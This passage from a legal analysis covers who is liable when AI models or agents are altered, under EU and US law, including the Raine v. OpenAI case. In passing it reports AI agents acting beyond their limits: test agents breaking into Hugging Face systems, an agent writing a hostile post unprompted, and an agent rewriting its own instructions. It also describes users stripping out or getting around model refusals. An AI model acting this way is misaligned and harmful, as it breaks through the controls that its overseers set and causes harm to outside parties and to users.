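
Removing a model's refusals easily meets the second part. The first part could, oddly, favor a developer that never considered this change. If the developer's risk assessment said that users would probably remove the refusals, the change was foreseen, so the user may not become a manufacturer. A developer that never considered the possibility can more easily argue that the user became one. But ignoring an obvious risk can also count against the developer, because courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether the original product was defective.

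Putting a product into service means using it in the course of a commercial activity. A company that alters an agent and uses it for its business can therefore become a manufacturer, while a hobbyist who alters a model at home and keeps it there normally can't. The hobbyist may still be liable under national law for carelessness.

The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, though the volunteers who wrote it are not. It is uncertain whether an open-weight model qualifies, because the recitals describe software that anyone may freely use and modify, but some model licences restrict use.

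### Evidence and fault under the directive

An injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The defendant can make a similar request for the claimant's evidence. Courts must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. They can also order a party to present technical evidence in an understandable form, which could mean a readable history of a model's versions instead of raw logs.

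The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but a court must presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence it was required to disclose
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, including a rule that it must be able to keep logs
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use.

A court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely. According to the European Union's recitals, a person claiming against the developer of an AI system can show this difficulty without explaining how the system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, possibly with a sound comparison of the weights or a well-designed replay.

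The effect of the user's fault depends on who was hurt. Suppose a courier company alters a delivery robot that was already defective, and both the alteration and the defect contribute to an accident. If the robot injures a pedestrian, the alteration does not reduce the developer's liability to the pedestrian, although the developer may be able to recover part of the compensation from the courier company. If a private owner alters a robot and is then injured by it, the court may reduce or remove the developer's liability. The developer can't use its terms of service to exclude liability to the pedestrian or the owner.

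### National laws before the deadline

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and it applies from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In September, the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) listed Croatia and Lithuania among the countries that had adopted laws, with twelve others at the draft stage and seven at an earlier stage. The law firm Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain.

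In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts there must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. National laws may also differ in ways that affect these disputes. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the draft laws differed on disclosure and on the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

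The directive does not help much with claims against a user who isn't a manufacturer, because those claims usually require proof of fault under national law. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over whether to bring such rules back.

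### When a modifier becomes the provider under the AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers but gives injured people no right to compensation. Under Article 25, another party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
2. It substantially modifies the system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, for example by using a general chatbot to screen job applicants.

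A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in the conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's safety requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must give the new provider the information and technical access needed to comply. It can avoid this duty by stating clearly beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 is in the same section of the Act as the logging duties of Articles 19 and 26, so it should follow the same postponed timetable.

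A separate test applies to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies one becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The resulting duties cover only the modification. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one that the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

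Few users who alter a model's behaviour will come near this threshold. The computing power needed to fine-tune a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the one-third threshold is about 5 trillion. Cao and colleagues weakened this model's refusals in an experiment with 1,600 instructions, which contain about half a million tokens if each has perhaps 300. Each pass through that data uses about one ten-millionth of the threshold, and removing refusals may not require any training.

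The guideline is therefore little help in judging whether a change was dangerous. A company whose change fails the compute test can still be liable for harm, because the Product Liability Directive has its own definition of substantial modification.

### American rules on altered products

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. The traditional rule holds a seller liable only if the product reached the user without substantial change. Many states now focus on whether the change was foreseeable and whether it caused the harm.

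In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court held that a manufacturer need not design safeguards that nobody can get around. Gerald Robinson injured his hand when it went through a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine. His employer had cut the hole to suit its way of making beads. A jury put 40% of the blame on the manufacturer, but the court dismissed the claim against it, despite evidence that the manufacturer knew of the employer's practice.

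The same court has since limited that protection. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), it allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable guard because there was evidence that the manufacturer had purposely designed the forklift to work without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), it held that a manufacturer may have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard, even if the removal defeats a claim about the design. The case concerned a meat grinder, and a jury had put 5% of the blame on its manufacturer and 95% on the employer that removed the guard.

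A developer that publishes a model's weights could rely on *Robinson* if a user removes the model's refusals. An injured person might cite *Lopez* in response, because a model that runs just as well without refusals resembles a forklift that works without its guard. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer that trained the model to refuse did not intend people to use it without refusals. The comparison is much closer if the developer supplied a setting that turns the safeguard off.

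California law is less favourable to manufacturers. Under the state's standard jury instructions, misuse or modification is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise, the jury can divide the blame.

The effect of shared fault also varies between states. Suppose a user alters a system, suffers a loss of $1 million and is 60% to blame. In California the user could recover $400,000 from the developer. In Florida the user would normally get nothing, because a 2023 change in the law prevents anyone more than half to blame for their own injury from recovering. This rule doesn't bar claims by injured bystanders, such as the plaintiffs in the Tesla case.

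### AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't use the defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault.

A developer sued in California can still argue that the user rewrote an agent's instructions. If the logs show that the agent rewrote them itself, neither the developer nor the user can use the agent's autonomy as a defence. Under this law, the operator of MJ Rathbun, for example, could not have defeated a claim merely by proving that the agent wrote the hostile post without being told to, but could still have argued that such a post was unforeseeable.

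Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. Under the bill, a deployer that substantially modifies or intentionally misuses a system would be liable as a developer for the harm this causes. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and does not appear to have become law. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in autumn 2026 senators from both parties were still pushing for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability for its misuse.

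### Raine v. OpenAI

Some users get past a safeguard without changing any file. OpenAI says Adam Raine did this before his death by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI had technology that could stop harmful conversations and used it for requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. The law firm Tyson & Mendes calls this perhaps the most startling factual allegation in the complaint.

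In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI argued that the harm came at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (Futurism). The company said he had broken rules against using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm and bypassing its safety measures (Gizmodo). On causation, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to find fault in everyone else (PC Gamer).

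The rules on altered products don't fit this case well, because the model was the same before and after the conversations. OpenAI has to rely on misuse and causation instead. The user's rule violations are weak evidence of unforeseeable misuse, since a company that forbids users to bypass its safeguards has foreseen that some will try. OpenAI also acknowledged the day the family sued that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations (Los Angeles Times (2025)).

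The causation argument is stronger because Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and the repeated referrals to help bear directly on whether ChatGPT's other answers made a difference. But California law requires only that the product be a substantial factor in the death, so earlier risk factors do not rule out liability.

The full transcripts are under seal, so outsiders can't judge which side quotes them fairly. An expert with access could send Adam's final requests to the same model version twice, once in a new conversation and once at the end of the logged one. If the model refused only in the new conversation, that would support the claim that long conversations weakened its safeguards, but it would not show whether a refusal would have saved him.

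No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence in this case. OpenAI faces many similar disputes. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what the user planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed in October 2026, accusing the company of a range of illegal conduct.

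### Four findings in one case

In the delivery robot example, suppose the developer is outside the European Union, an importer sold the robot to the courier company, and the robot hit a pedestrian. An importer is liable alongside a foreign manufacturer, so the pedestrian has three possible defendants: the developer, the importer and the courier company. The table shows the likely results under the directive.

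| Finding | Courier company (user) | Developer | Importer (intermediary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company removed a safeguard, and this caused the harm | Liable as a manufacturer if the change was substantial, otherwise for carelessness under national law | Not liable if it proves that the defect probably arose later and outside its control | Has the same defence |
| The change was irrelevant | Not liable for the change | Liable if the robot was defective as supplied | Liable alongside the developer |
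| The change was foreseeable and easy | May be liable for carelessness even if the change wasn't substantial | Liable for the full loss if the design was defective | Liable alongside the developer |
| The evidence is missing | Depends on its role in the case and on national law | May be unable to prove a later defect and may face a presumption | Faces similar problems |

**The removed safeguard caused the harm.** The developer has less to prove than someone claiming that the courier company made the change. The illustrative 50% chance that a user altered the system and thereby caused the harm was calculated using an 80% chance that this user, and not someone else, made the alteration. If any alteration would have been outside the developer's control, the developer doesn't need to show who made it, so the 80% drops out and the chance rises to 62%. The developer might therefore escape liability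 even if the pedestrian can't prove who made the change. In New York, *Robinson* would also protect the developer from a claim about the design, though perhaps not from a claim about its warnings.

**The change was irrelevant.** Suppose the company changed only the robot's spoken greetings, and the original and altered versions hit the pedestrian equally often in replays. The developer can't blame the change in Europe or the United States. If the company had made a substantial modification to another part, it could avoid liability as a manufacturer by proving that the defect was in a part the modification didn't affect. The replay matters more than the firmware comparison, which would show a difference in both cases.

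**The change was foreseeable and easy.** Suppose the menu had a switch that stopped the robot from slowing down near people, and the developer knew many customers used the switch to save time. In Europe, foreseeable use is part of the test for a defect, and recital 31 extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. If the design was defective, the developer can't reduce the pedestrian's compensation by pointing to the company's fault. In California, the misuse defence would probably fail, and the jury could divide the blame. In New York, the pedestrian would rely on *Lopez*, because the developer built the robot to run without the safeguard.

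**The evidence is missing.** The result depends on who lost it and when:

- **The developer refuses a disclosure order.** A European court must presume a defect, and the claimant doesn't have to prove that the developer meant to hide anything.
- **The developer deleted its logs before anyone sued.** The presumption may not apply, because the disclosure duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The claimant could still rely on the rule for excessively difficult cases, and without the logs the developer may be unable to prove that the defect arose later.
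- **The courier company wiped the robot.** If it is a defendant with a manufacturer's liability, it faces the same disclosure rules as the developer. If the pedestrian sued only the developer, the company is an outsider, and the directive leaves disclosure by outsiders to national law. The pedestrian should therefore consider suing both, or ask a court early for an order to preserve the robot.
- **The injured person is the user and wiped the system.** The directive contains no presumption against claimants. National law determines the sanction.

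In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic evidence that it should have kept for litigation and that can't be restored or replaced. If the party was careless, the court can do only what is needed to cure the harm to the other side, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. If the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it. State courts have their own rules.

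The timing of a deletion is important. A user who reinstalls the original model as part of a monthly routine may have destroyed the evidence innocently. Reinstalling it an hour after receiving a lawyer's letter is evidence of intent, although it doesn't show what the deleted model contained.

### The dispute over incentives

Developers object to liability for changes they can't control. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can cheaply remove its refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. If every altered copy could lead to a claim, developers might stop publishing weights, which would hurt the researchers and small companies that use them responsibly.

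Critics can reply that developers control the decision to publish and can test beforehand how easily the safeguards can be removed. The law also doesn't hold developers liable for every alteration. Under the directive, a developer that has given up control of a model can defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose later. But developers still have reason to worry, because nobody yet knows whether a court would treat easily removed refusals as a defect in the original model.

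Critics complain that the company holding the records can choose which story the public hears. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, make a version of this argument about an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. They want investigators to start with the company's decisions instead of the model's behaviour. By their account, OpenAI staff decided not to stop the test after an alert on 27 June, and the company resumed the work on 7 July after its agents had compromised an internal system. Nearly all the public information came from two reports, a blog post and a conference talk, and OpenAI or Hugging Face produced all but one of these.

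That incident shows how much outsiders depend on what the companies involved publish. It is not an example of a developer blaming a user, because no outside user had altered anything. But in a dispute over alteration, a company could release the logs of a user's suspicious requests while withholding the record of its own update.

The strongest argument for developers is that the user holds most of the records when the model runs from downloaded weights. A general presumption against developers whenever evidence is missing would benefit users who wipe their machines. Keeping every conversation for years would also put intimate information at risk.

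Both complaints suggest that whoever could reasonably have kept a record should bear the consequences of losing it. The directive's presumption partly does this for defendants but doesn't cover claimants or users who aren't parties to the case. Rule 37(e) applies to both sides of a lawsuit, but only once they should expect one. By then, an agent's logs from the day of the incident may already be gone.
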